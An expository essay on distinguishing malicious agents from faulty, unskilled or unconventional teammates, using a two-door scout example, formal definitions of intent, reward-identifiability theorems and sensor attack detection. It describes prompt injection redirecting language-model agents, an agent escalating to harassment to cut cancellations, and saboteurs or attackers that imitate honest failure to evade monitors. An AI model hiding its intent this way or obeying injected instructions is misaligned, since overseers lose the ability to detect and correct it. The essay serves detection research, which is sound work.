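# Telling malicious teammates apart from faulty, incompetent or unconventional ones

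## Four reasons a teammate may harm its team

A cooperative team is a group of agents that act in the same environment and share a single score. The agents may be people, robots, programs that learned to play a game, or language models working on a task together. Any one of them can lower the score for all. A robot's camera may have failed, a player may be bad at the game, two capable partners may have learned different signals, or a teammate may want the team to lose. The sensible response could be a repair, training, a conversation or expulsion, depending on the cause, but an observer usually sees only what a teammate did and what happened next.

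Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard setup. At each step the world is in some state $s$, and every agent picks an action $a$. An agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation. All agents receive the same reward. The team return, $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, is the expected total reward that two policies earn together in an episode. The best response to $\pi_1$, written $BR(\pi_1)$, is the partner policy that earns the highest return with it. *ROTATE* counts a teammate as competent if its return with its best response reaches some threshold, regardless of how well it does with its actual partner.

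### Two doors and four scouts

A scout and its partner face each other across a room with a door in each side wall. Supplies are behind one of the doors, with equal probability. The scout sees evidence of which door it is and sends one word, "left" or "right", and the partner then opens a door. The team scores 1 if the supplies are there and 0 otherwise, so the team return is the probability that the partner opens the correct door. Because they face each other, the scout's left is the partner's right. The partner assumes that the scout speaks from the scout's own point of view.

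Suppose the supplies are on the scout's right. Four different scouts all say "left", and each time the partner walks into an empty room.

- One scout has a sensor with swapped wires. The display shows "left", and the scout reports the display faithfully.
- One scout reads clues badly. It sees footprints at the right-hand door, decides that somebody has already carried the supplies out, and picks the other door. Over many episodes it names the correct door 60% of the time.
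- One scout knows where the supplies are and says "left" because the door is on its partner's left.
- One scout knows where the supplies are and says "left" because it wants the team to fail.

| Scout | Return with the present partner | Return with its best response | What would restore the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sensor | 0 | 1 | Rewiring the sensor |
| Misread clues | 0.6 | 0.6 | A better way of reading clues |
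| Partner's side | 0 | 1 | A partner that knows the convention |
| Saboteur | 0 | 1 if it always lies, 0.5 if it answers at random | A change in what the scout wants |

The saboteur passes Wang and colleagues' competence threshold because a scout that always lies is as informative as one that never lies. A partner that opened the opposite door would score 1 with it. A cleverer saboteur would notice that its partner was doing this and start choosing its word by coin flip, and then no partner could score above 0.5. But a saboteur that always lies behaves the same way as the scout with the reversed sensor and the scout that speaks from its partner's side, so a record of doors and words is not enough to tell the three apart.

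### Defining the four causes

A scout observes the state, chooses a word and sends it to its partner. A **fault** is a breakdown in sensing, acting or communicating that the agent did not choose. Repairing the fault restores the return without any change to the agent's policy. For example, the rule "report what the display shows" is a good policy for a scout whose display works.

**Weak skill** means that an agent has the goal of helping the team succeed but has limited ability to find good actions. Its sensor and communication channel work, but its policy earns less reward than a better policy could from the same observations. Pairing the agent with a new partner does not help.

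An **unfamiliar convention** is an arbitrary but workable way of signaling or dividing work that the agent's current partner does not share. The agent shares the team's goal, but its policy earns a high return only with a partner that responds well to it, and the current partner does not. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if the objects differ. A teammate that always takes the first object is as good as one that always takes the second, but no single policy is optimal with both.

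**Malice** is choosing an action because it lowers the team return. This definition concerns the agent's reasons, while the other three concern how its performance falls short. Wang and colleagues similarly define sabotage as a property of an objective. In their example, a robot chef in a narrow corridor kitchen cooks well, but if a partner comes too close, it stops for the rest of the episode and blocks the way. The robot may have learned this same behavior from an objective that puts safety first or from one that rewards a large gap between what the best partner and the current partner can achieve.

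The everyday word "malice" is too vague to use without such a definition. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, urges legislatures to drop "maliciously" because it has no fixed meaning. The Code replaces such words with four mental states: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently.

### A counterfactual test for intent

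To test the "because" in the definition of malice, we can ask whether the agent would still choose the act if it did not harm the team. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formalizes this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) compares alternatives instead. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

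In symbols, let $u$ be the agent's own utility, $a$ the action it took and $O$ a set of outcomes. The agent acted in order to affect $O$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[u(a') \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it}]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The requirement of a smallest set keeps mere by-products out.

A saboteur scout has a utility of 1 when the team fails and 0 when it succeeds, so lying is worth 1 and telling the truth is worth 0. If its partner were going to open the wrong door whatever it heard, telling the truth would also be worth 1, and the scout would have no reason to lie. This shows that the scout lies in order to make the team fail. The scout with the reversed sensor has the team's score as its utility and believes that "left" leads to the supplies. Guaranteeing that "right" leads to failure would give it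 no reason to say "right", so it did not intend the failure it caused.

The calculation uses the agent's beliefs. Both papers discuss an old philosophical case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by that act. An agent can also intend harm and cause none. If a malicious scout has a reversed sensor, it names the door it believes to be empty and sends its partner to the supplies. The scout is still malicious even though the team scores 1.

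Intent also requires a choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not count an action as intended if it was the only one available, so a scout whose jammed transmitter can send only "left" intends nothing by sending it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) has a related precondition in its method for judging recorded runs. The method first scores the agent's agency. If the score is high enough, it looks for evidence of intention in the run and in generated scenarios close to it.

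"Harm" also implies a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a counterfactual account, in which a decision harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not taken it. Whether a teammate has done harm therefore depends on what we assume would have happened instead. If the scout says nothing, its partner guesses and scores 0.5 on average, whereas an honest and accurate report would raise the score to 1. A scout that knows the answer and keeps quiet has harmed the team if the baseline is an honest and accurate report, but not if the baseline is silence. For a teammate, the natural baseline is what a loyal agent with the same observations and abilities would have done.

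Hostility can also come in degrees. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) models another party that starts from a default strategy and shifts away from it in response to the agent's own strategy. The other party is friendly if a parameter $\beta$ is positive and hostile if it is negative. The size of $\beta$ represents ability, since it sets how far the other party can depart from its default. If a scout's default is a coin flip and its partner trusts its word, the formula implies that the scout names the correct door with probability $e^{\beta}/(1+e^{\beta})$. That is 88% at $\beta = 2$ and 12% at $\beta = -2$, but 52.5% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 47.5% at $\beta = -0.1$, so a weak friend and a weak enemy behave nearly alike.

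### Selfish and careless agents

A robot scout wants the charger in the supply room to itself, so it sends its partner to the other room. The team scores 0, as the scout knew it would. The scout would still have sent its partner away if the team had found supplies some other way. The harm is a side effect, as in Ward and colleagues' paper, where Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car along with it.

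Computer scientists who study shared networks draw the same line. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005), a "rational" machine departs from the agreed protocol only when it gains by doing so. A "Byzantine" machine may depart for any reason, such as a fault or a preference for harming the system. The label covers both faults and malice because the protocols are meant to work in either case. Game theorists separate selfishness from malice more sharply. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008), each player has some probability of being malicious, and a malicious player tries to maximize the total cost to everyone. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) similarly describes malicious agents as gaining utility from poor system performance or from others' losses.

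Some people will find the test too lenient on the selfish scout. Lawyers recognize an "indirect" intent that covers nearly certain side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect an insurance payout, but their own definition covers only direct intent, which requires the agent to desire the outcome. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* likewise reserves "intentionally" for a result that is the person's "conscious object", and lists "knowingly" separately. The selfish scout harms its team knowingly, which can be a good reason to remove it. But better incentives might also fix its behavior, while they would do little to change an agent that aims to harm its team.

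Greed does not always excuse the scout, though. If a rival pays the scout each time the team scores 0, the failure is the means to the money. Ward and colleagues count necessary means as intended, so this scout is a saboteur, however little it cares about the team. The case is less clear if the rival pays for the opening of the wrong door instead. If a model has separate variables for "wrong door" and "score of 0", the scout intends to cause the first but not the second. If the model merges them, the scout intends the team's failure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in the case of a runaway trolley that only a collision with a man on the track can stop. Whether the person who diverts the trolley intends the man's death depends on whether the model separates the collision from the death. They accept that intention is relative to a model. For judging teammates, it seems wise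 to merge variables that the agent cannot realistically separate.

A careless scout could have checked the footprints twice and did not bother. It does not want the failure; it wants to save effort. It may perform exactly like a scout with weak skill, except that it could do better today if it tried. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such agents with a degree of blameworthiness that needs no intent:

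$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \text{extra cost of the better action}}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under the chosen action than under the better one. $N$ must exceed every action's cost, and the larger it is, the less a given cost excuses the agent. If a second look would cut the chance of failure from 30% to 5%, $\delta$ is 0.25. With $N$ at 10, the blame for skipping the second look is 0.225 if its cost is 1, and 0.05 if its cost is 8. The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. In one of their examples, a lazy doctor never reads the warnings about a drug and sincerely believes it is safe, and they judge him by the probabilities he would have held had he read them. A scout that ignored a warning light on its sensor should be judged the same way. It is faulty and to blame, but not malicious.

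### Hijacked agents and their operators

Language-model agents read web pages, emails and files as they work, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a loyal scout might read a planted note saying that the team has swapped the names of the doors. The scout then says "left" in order to help. It has a false belief, and the malice belongs to whoever wrote the note. If the note instead tells the scout to make its partner fail, and the scout adopts that goal, the scout is malicious under the test for as long as the instruction governs its choices, since it picks words because they cause failure.

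The scout can still count as having intended this, because a goal given as text can pass the same test for intention as any other. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to get a user to say "banana". It steered the conversation toward the fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. When the user said "apple", it kept trying. By their definition, the model intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend "apple".

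An agent's intent can therefore differ from that of its operator, the person or organization that deploys it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by the operator's intent alone. It counts harm as unintentional if the operator did not seek it, whether the agent misread its goal, the operator configured the agent badly or an injected instruction redirected it. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The harm done by the scout that adopted the planted goal would also count as unintentional, because its operator is benign. Conversely, a malicious operator could deliberately swap the wires in a sensor, leaving an honest scout with a fault, and send it into the room. Watching the scout more closely would never reveal the sabotage, because the scout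 has no harmful intent to detect.

### Two causes at once

Several of the four causes can hold at once. A teammate can be both malicious and bad at its job, or have both a broken sensor and a strange convention. An agent with two motives is a harder case, because the simple form of the counterfactual test does not work on it.

Suppose a scout gains 1 if the team fails and another 1 from a bribe for falsely saying "left", but loses 0.5 through the effort of lying. It would still lie for the bribe if the lie did no harm, so the simple test finds no intent to harm. It would also lie for the harm if there were no bribe, so by the same test it seems to have had no motive at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise this problem with a man who plants a bomb under a table where two people he wants dead are having lunch, either of whom would have been reason enough. They solve it by considering sets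 of outcomes that are guaranteed whatever the agent does. Lying is worth 1.5 to the scout. Telling the truth is worth 1 if only the failure or only the bribe is guaranteed, but 2 if both are, which is enough to stop it lying. The smallest set that removes its reason to lie contains both outcomes, so it intended both. An observer who finds an innocent or merely greedy motive has therefore not ruled out a malicious one.

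### The two possible mistakes

An observer deciding whether a teammate is a saboteur can make a false accusation, by judging a faulty, weak or unconventional teammate to be malicious, or miss a saboteur, by judging it to be honest. Confusing the honest causes (faults, weakness and unconventional behavior) with each other is a smaller error, which usually means trying the wrong repair first.

In the door example, both mistakes lose the same amount, 0.5 points. A partner that expels the scout that speaks from its partner's side has to guess, and scores 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have scored by learning the convention. If it keeps trusting the saboteur, it scores 0, when guessing would have scored 0.5. In real teams the two losses are rarely equal. A saboteur can save its lie for the one decision that matters, and colleagues who wrongly call someone a traitor harm that person as well as the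 team's score. Given the same evidence, an observer who sets a higher bar for accusing anyone makes fewer false accusations but misses more saboteurs.

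## Why unusual behavior does not reveal intent

An observer can set the bar for an accusation high or low, but neither setting helps if the evidence has no bearing on intent. A record of actions has less bearing on it than people tend to assume, for the following reason:

1. A detector sees what a teammate does and what happens next. It does not see what the teammate wants.
2. A teammate's action depends on its beliefs about the situation, its skill at choosing, the conventions it uses and its goal, all at once.
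3. A change in one of these can have the same effect on the action as a change in another, or can cancel it out.
4. The same actions therefore fit several combinations, some with a harmful goal and some without.

If a scout does something that no other scout does, something about that scout is probably unusual, but we can't tell from the behavior alone whether its goal is the unusual part.

### Sixteen scouts

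In the two-door example, the supplies are on the scout's right, and each factor can have two settings. The scout's belief about the supplies is correct or reversed. Its code is either the one its partner expects, where "left" means the scout's left, or the partner's-side code. When planning, it picks either the word that best serves its goal or, as an extreme form of weak skill, the word that serves it worst. Its goal is for the team to succeed or to fail. That makes 16 possible scouts, seven of which are in the table.

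| Belief | Code | Planning | Goal | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies on the right | Scout's side | Best word | Success | "right" |
| Supplies on the left | Scout's side | Best word | Success | "left" |
| Supplies on the right | Partner's side | Best word | Success | "left" |
| Supplies on the right | Scout's side | Worst word | Success | "left" |
| Supplies on the right | Scout's side | Best word | Failure | "left" |
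| Supplies on the left | Partner's side | Best word | Failure | "left" |
| Supplies on the left | Scout's side | Best word | Failure | "right" |

Each reversal swaps the word, and two reversals cancel, so a scout with an odd number of reversals says "left" and sends its partner into the empty room. Eight of the 16 scouts do this, and four of them want the team to fail. Four of the eight that say "right" also want the team to fail. Watching more episodes doesn't help if the settings don't change, because the same eight scouts will be wrong every time.

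Counting combinations does not assign them probabilities. An observer who thinks that scouts rarely pick the worst word on purpose-built equipment with a good record will give those rows less weight, and may be right to. But the observer already held that opinion and did not get it from the word "left".

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this. The paper is about machines that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

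Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with two objects. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state, and represents what the agent wants. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it represents everything that turns what the agent wants into what it does. For a scout, that includes the sensor, the skill and the code. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They also assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching.

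Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

That planner is rather artificial, but there is a more natural way to get the same trouble. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The negative of a rational planner is anti-rational, meaning that it picks whatever is worst by the agent's own standards. Then

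$$-p(-R) = p(R),$$

so an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward acts exactly like the rational agent. If $R$ is the team's score, the possibilities for two simple scouts are as follows.

| Planner | Reward, if the scout always names the correct door | Reward, if it always names the wrong door |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | $R$ | $-R$ |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | $-R$ | $R$ |
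| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule whatever the reward | $0$ | $0$ |

The right-hand column contains a saboteur, a loyal scout that always chooses badly, and a scout that has no goals and names the wrong door out of fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann construct their rational pair by defining a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. For the scout that is always wrong, this reward is 1 exactly when the team fails, so it is the same as the saboteur's utility.

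A wrong guess about the reward can be expensive for anyone who acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the expense as regret, the gap between the return of the best policy for a reward function and the return of the policy in use. They borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. The reason is that a policy's returns under $R$ and $-R$ are exact opposites, so its two regrets add up to the whole distance between the best and worst policies:

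$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

At least one of them must then be at least half that distance. Suppose a helper opens a door for the scout without knowing whether the scout wants the supplies found or missed. If it commits to either door, it may lose the whole point. If it flips a coin, it loses half a point on average whichever the scout wants, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, after earlier proofs that no optimization method beats the others across all possible problems.

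The scout's partner is better placed than this helper because it already knows what the team wants. It needs to know the scout's goal only to decide what to do about the scout. The regret theorem therefore matters less to a team than the fact that the scout's recorded behavior is consistent with both a malicious teammate and an incompetent one.

### Why more environments do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, has its own, much milder ambiguity. Economists have a parallel field called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields and point out that both assume people maximize expected reward given their beliefs. This assumption fixes the planner before anyone looks at the data.

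Some ambiguity remains, but much of it is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves just like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The difference is one of units, like dollars and cents. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a larger family of equivalent rewards, which differ by a term of the form

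$$\Phi(s) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state, $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is the discount on future rewards. The agent gets a bonus for being in a state and pays a charge for the state it expects to enter next. Over time everything cancels except the bonus for the starting state, which no action can change.

Amin and Singh separate these harmless cases from a more serious one, in which two rewards really differ but lead to the same behavior in the environment being observed. Observing the agent in other environments can help tell such rewards apart. The selfish scout from earlier, which wants the charger in the supply room to itself, sends its partner to the empty room, as a saboteur would. If somebody moves the charger to the empty room, the selfish scout sends its partner to the supplies, but the saboteur does not. Amin and Singh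 prove that an experimenter who can choose any rules for how actions change the state can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a small number of well-chosen experiments. The one exception is an agent with a constant reward, because all behavior is equally good for it in every experiment.

All of this depends on the agent being optimal. If a scout is rational, the observer may be unsure of the units of its reward but can still determine the sign, and so tell whether the scout wants success or failure. If the planner is also unknown, the observer can no longer determine the sign, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no set of environments would change this, because the identity $-p(-R) = p(R)$ holds in every one of them. Even if the observer moves the charger, adds a third door or doubles the stakes, a loyal scout that picks the worst action for the team still does exactly what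 the saboteur does.

An observer can't always predict what an agent will do, even when the observer knows the agent is competent and rational. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and the patient's blood pressure. Its patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal models that fit everything the observer has seen so far but imply different best treatments, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

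The same paper shows that behavior can only put bounds on how much harm an agent believes it is doing. Suppose two treatments each cure half of the patients. They might cure the same half, so that choosing one over the other harms nobody, or opposite halves, so that the choice harms half of the patients. An agent could believe either and act the same way. These bounds also assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility. With a suspected saboteur, the real utility may differ from the measured one, and the observer can assume nothing about how the two are related. The paper finds that in such cases the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choices in new environments.

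### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this with planner–reward pairs, measuring a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

A program that generates the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with a policy can also run the planner on the reward to get the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into an indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero, so the indifferent pair is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. The same is true of the rational planner with its invented reward, and of the negative of that pair. We therefore cannot confidently reject any of these pairs by preferring short programs, and the program for $(-p, -R)$ is only two minus signs longer than the one for $(p, R)$.

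Even this small difference disappears for a scout that is always wrong, because both explanations contain exactly one negation. The saboteur explanation combines a rational planner with a negated score, while the loyal bungler explanation combines a negated planner with the original score.

Other measures of simplicity are not much better. Counting running time as well does little to rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favors pairs with a trivial planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would not help either, because other artificial pairs can split the complexity in any proportion. Program length also depends on the programming language. In a contrived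 language the correct pair could be a single character, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

They go further and conjecture that the pair humans would find reasonable is more complex than the artificial ones. They argue that it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures.

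This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. A reasonable account of a mind may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate its behavior, if the behavior actually came about that way. Similar reasoning would seem to imply that physicists can't find laws of nature, since "these events simply happen" fits all of their data. But the sabotage problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because it depends on the sign of the reward, and the argument about minus signs holds however complex the reasonable account may be.

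The rival pairs of planner and reward make the same predictions, so an observer who only wants to forecast the scout's next word doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters when someone wants to change the scout, because better planning would help a loyal but incompetent scout and make a clumsy saboteur more dangerous.

### Objections, and what they assume

The obvious objection is that anti-rational planners hardly exist. People make mistakes, but almost nobody reliably does the opposite of what would serve them. This is surely true, and it is also exactly the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. To find how probable a policy is for an agent with reward $R$, one has to average over planners:

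$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The term $P(p)$ represents how common each planner is, and watching this one agent cannot tell us that. The objection is also weaker than it seems for a team, because an ordinary fault, such as a pair of swapped wires, has the same effect on a scout's words as an anti-rational planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which everyone is rational. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is a sensible choice in both cases given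 what she believes. An observer must therefore assume something about her beliefs to infer her goal from the call.

People judge one another's intentions all the time and often agree, so one objection is that the problem can't be as hopeless as the theorem suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about what others want and how they reason, which they call normative assumptions. These assumptions don't come from observation alone, and they vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison that found Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

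Programs that imitate these judgments need the assumptions spelled out. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that infers whether a cartoon robot is helping or hindering another character. The model assumes that both characters are approximately rational and that the robot's attitude takes one of five values. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that infers mental states with a language model, includes a prompt stating that actions at odds with an agent's belief are very unlikely unless the agent's goal is to hinder.

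Such assumptions can work well where they are safe. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Its designers could safely assume that most travelers want to reach their destinations, but an observer who suspects sabotage can't assume that a teammate wants the team to succeed.

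The best technical objection is that models of bounded rationality can infer goals even from failed plans. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that observes an agent looking for a gem in a maze with locked doors. In one run, the agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realizing that it needed to collect two more keys first, and gets stuck. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because it models agents as planning only a limited number of steps ahead, carrying out the partial plan and then planning again. Such a short-sighted agent would have little reason to use its key on that door unless it wanted the blue gem.

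This shows that failure does not always hide an agent's goal, and that an observer can do better than treating every mistake as random noise. But the program starts with a list of possible goals and assumes that the agent is always trying to reach one of them. If the list contains only gems, the program cannot conclude that the agent wanted to get stuck, whatever the agent does. That goal could easily be added, but the program would then have to compare a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted one that wastes the key on purpose, and its conclusion would depend on how common it assumed each kind to be. More generally, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) states that one can in principle estimate an agent's biases from its behavior, given enough data and an accurate model of how the behavior arises.

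Results are mixed on how accurate the model has to be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A longer treatment by the same researchers, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argues that no realistic model of human behavior will ever be free of such errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives more grounds for optimism. It also constructs small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it identifies reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. The constructed biases are designed to mislead, so they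 are less worrying for an observer of honest teammates than for one who may be watching a saboteur imitate honest failure.

### What can break the tie

Behavior alone leaves out specific information about an agent, which suggests what else an observer needs to know. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) notes that a planner and a reward together contain more information than the policy they produce, but that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. Other facts about an agent can be inferred in the same way. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent with a known utility must choose between two treatments, and the point at which it switches from one to the other reveals how effective it believes each to be.

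The scout's planner includes its belief, code and planning, which an observer can try to check one at a time. Eight of the 16 scouts say "left" when the supplies are on the right. If an engineer finds that the sensor works, four remain. If the partner then confirms that the scout uses the expected code, two remain, the loyal scout that picks the worst word and the saboteur. At each of these stages, half of the remaining scouts are malicious, so knowing about faults helps little without some view of which planners are plausible. An observer willing to rule out planners that always pick the worst word can conclude that the scout is a saboteur.

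Evidence of skill can support that judgment. A scout that has solved harder problems probably isn't choosing the worst word by accident. But its past choices demonstrate skill only if the observer knows what the scout was trying to do at the time. Looking inside the agent also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and another that estimates them from Bob's behavior. Reading the program would show which version of Alice is playing, as long as a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

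*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. Suppose the user overlooks half of all wins, so a machine that pays out 80% of the time seems to pay out 40% of the time. This user's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of a user who notices every win but whose machines pay out half as often. The paper proves that no method based on the choices alone can beat random guessing at telling the two users apart. Interventions, by contrast, directly change one of the hidden factors, such as the payout rates.

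They then let the observer interfere by forcing a run of losses on one machine. This can expose confirmation bias, in which a user who is confident in a machine dismisses its losses. An accurate user gives up on the machine, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps playing it. The observer can calculate in advance how many losses it needs for a given error rate. But the test cannot distinguish a user who merely overlooks wins from an accurate user, because both notice every loss and react in the same way.

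An intervention on a scout is likewise useful only if the rival explanations predict different responses to it. If the partner lets the scout see the supplies directly, bypassing the sensor, a loyal scout with swapped wires switches to "right", while a saboteur keeps saying "left". If the partner instead announces that it will open the door opposite to the one it hears, both scouts switch to "right". The saboteur does so to make its partner open the empty room, and the loyal scout does so because it believes the supplies are on the left. The partner therefore still can't tell which kind of scout it has.

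## Telling attacks from faults in sensors, machines and messages

A partner that hears only "left" and "right" can't tell swapped wires from sabotage. Engineers who protect robots, power grids and computer networks usually have more evidence for separating faults from attacks, such as several sensors that measure the same thing, a mathematical model of the machine, or signed messages. An attack here means deliberate tampering with a reading, a command or a message, often by an outsider who has broken into the network, so a team that detects an attack still has to find out who is behind it.

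*An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Basile, Gupta and colleagues, 2006) presents an early method for networks of small, cheap sensors. These networks are prone to both errors and tampering, and the right recovery depends on which has happened. The method uses hidden Markov models, which describe something that moves between unobserved states and produces readings that depend on the current state. It models the normal behavior of the environment and the behavior of the corrupted data, then uses the structure of the models to identify the kind of error or attack. For example, a thermometer stuck at 10 degrees gives the same reading whatever state the weather is in. Basile and colleagues demonstrated the method on a month of data from sensors on Great Duck Island. Such a method can tell attacks from errors only if attackers corrupt data in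 ways that broken hardware does not.

### Brief faults and lasting ones

Most sensors fail now and then and recover, as a GPS receiver does when a car drives through a tunnel. Older methods treated any sensor that disagreed with the others as compromised. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, gave each sensor an allowance for such lapses. Their method works as follows:

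1. Each sensor reports an interval, which is its measurement plus or minus a margin $\varepsilon$. The measurement is faulty if the true value lies outside the interval.
2. Each sensor may produce at most $e$ faulty measurements in any $w$ consecutive ones.
3. If two sensors' intervals do not overlap, at least one of the measurements is faulty, because the true value can't be in both.
4. If sensors $i$ and $j$ disagree in this way more than $e_i + e_j$ times within the shorter of their two windows, at least one of them has exceeded its allowance.
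5. If at most $a$ sensors are under attack, a sensor with such a conflict with more than $a$ others must be one of them. Otherwise all of those others would be under attack, which is too many.

Suppose a scout has three sensors, each allowed one error in ten readings. If two of them disagree three times in ten readings, at least one of the two must have made two or more errors. If one sensor conflicts in this way with both of the others, and at most one sensor is under attack, that sensor is the one under attack.

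Park and colleagues tested the method on a ground robot that measured its speed with a GPS unit and a wheel sensor on each side. They set the allowances from four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow, where the tires sometimes slipped. They then added simulated attacks on one sensor at a time to data from 17 more runs. The table gives the percentage of checks that raised an alarm.

| Condition | Older method | Window of 10 | Window of 50 | Window of 200 |
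|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (false alarms) | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker adds a constant 0.8 m/s | 62.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker adds a random amount up to 0.8 m/s | 4.9 | 36.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Attacker reads the other sensors and picks a value to match | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Longer windows helped against the simple attacks, although detection took slightly longer. They didn't help against an attacker who knew the other sensors' readings and chose a value that made the combined estimate as uncertain as possible without standing out.

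The method provably never raises a false alarm if the allowances are correct. But Park and colleagues define an attacked sensor as one that ever exceeds its allowance, and they deliberately count permanent faults as attacks. A scout whose wires stay swapped would therefore count as attacked, while a saboteur that corrupted one reading in ten would pass for a sensor with ordinary lapses. The method separates brief problems from lasting ones, which matches the difference between faults and attacks only if hardware always recovers and attackers always persist.

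### Where the disturbance enters

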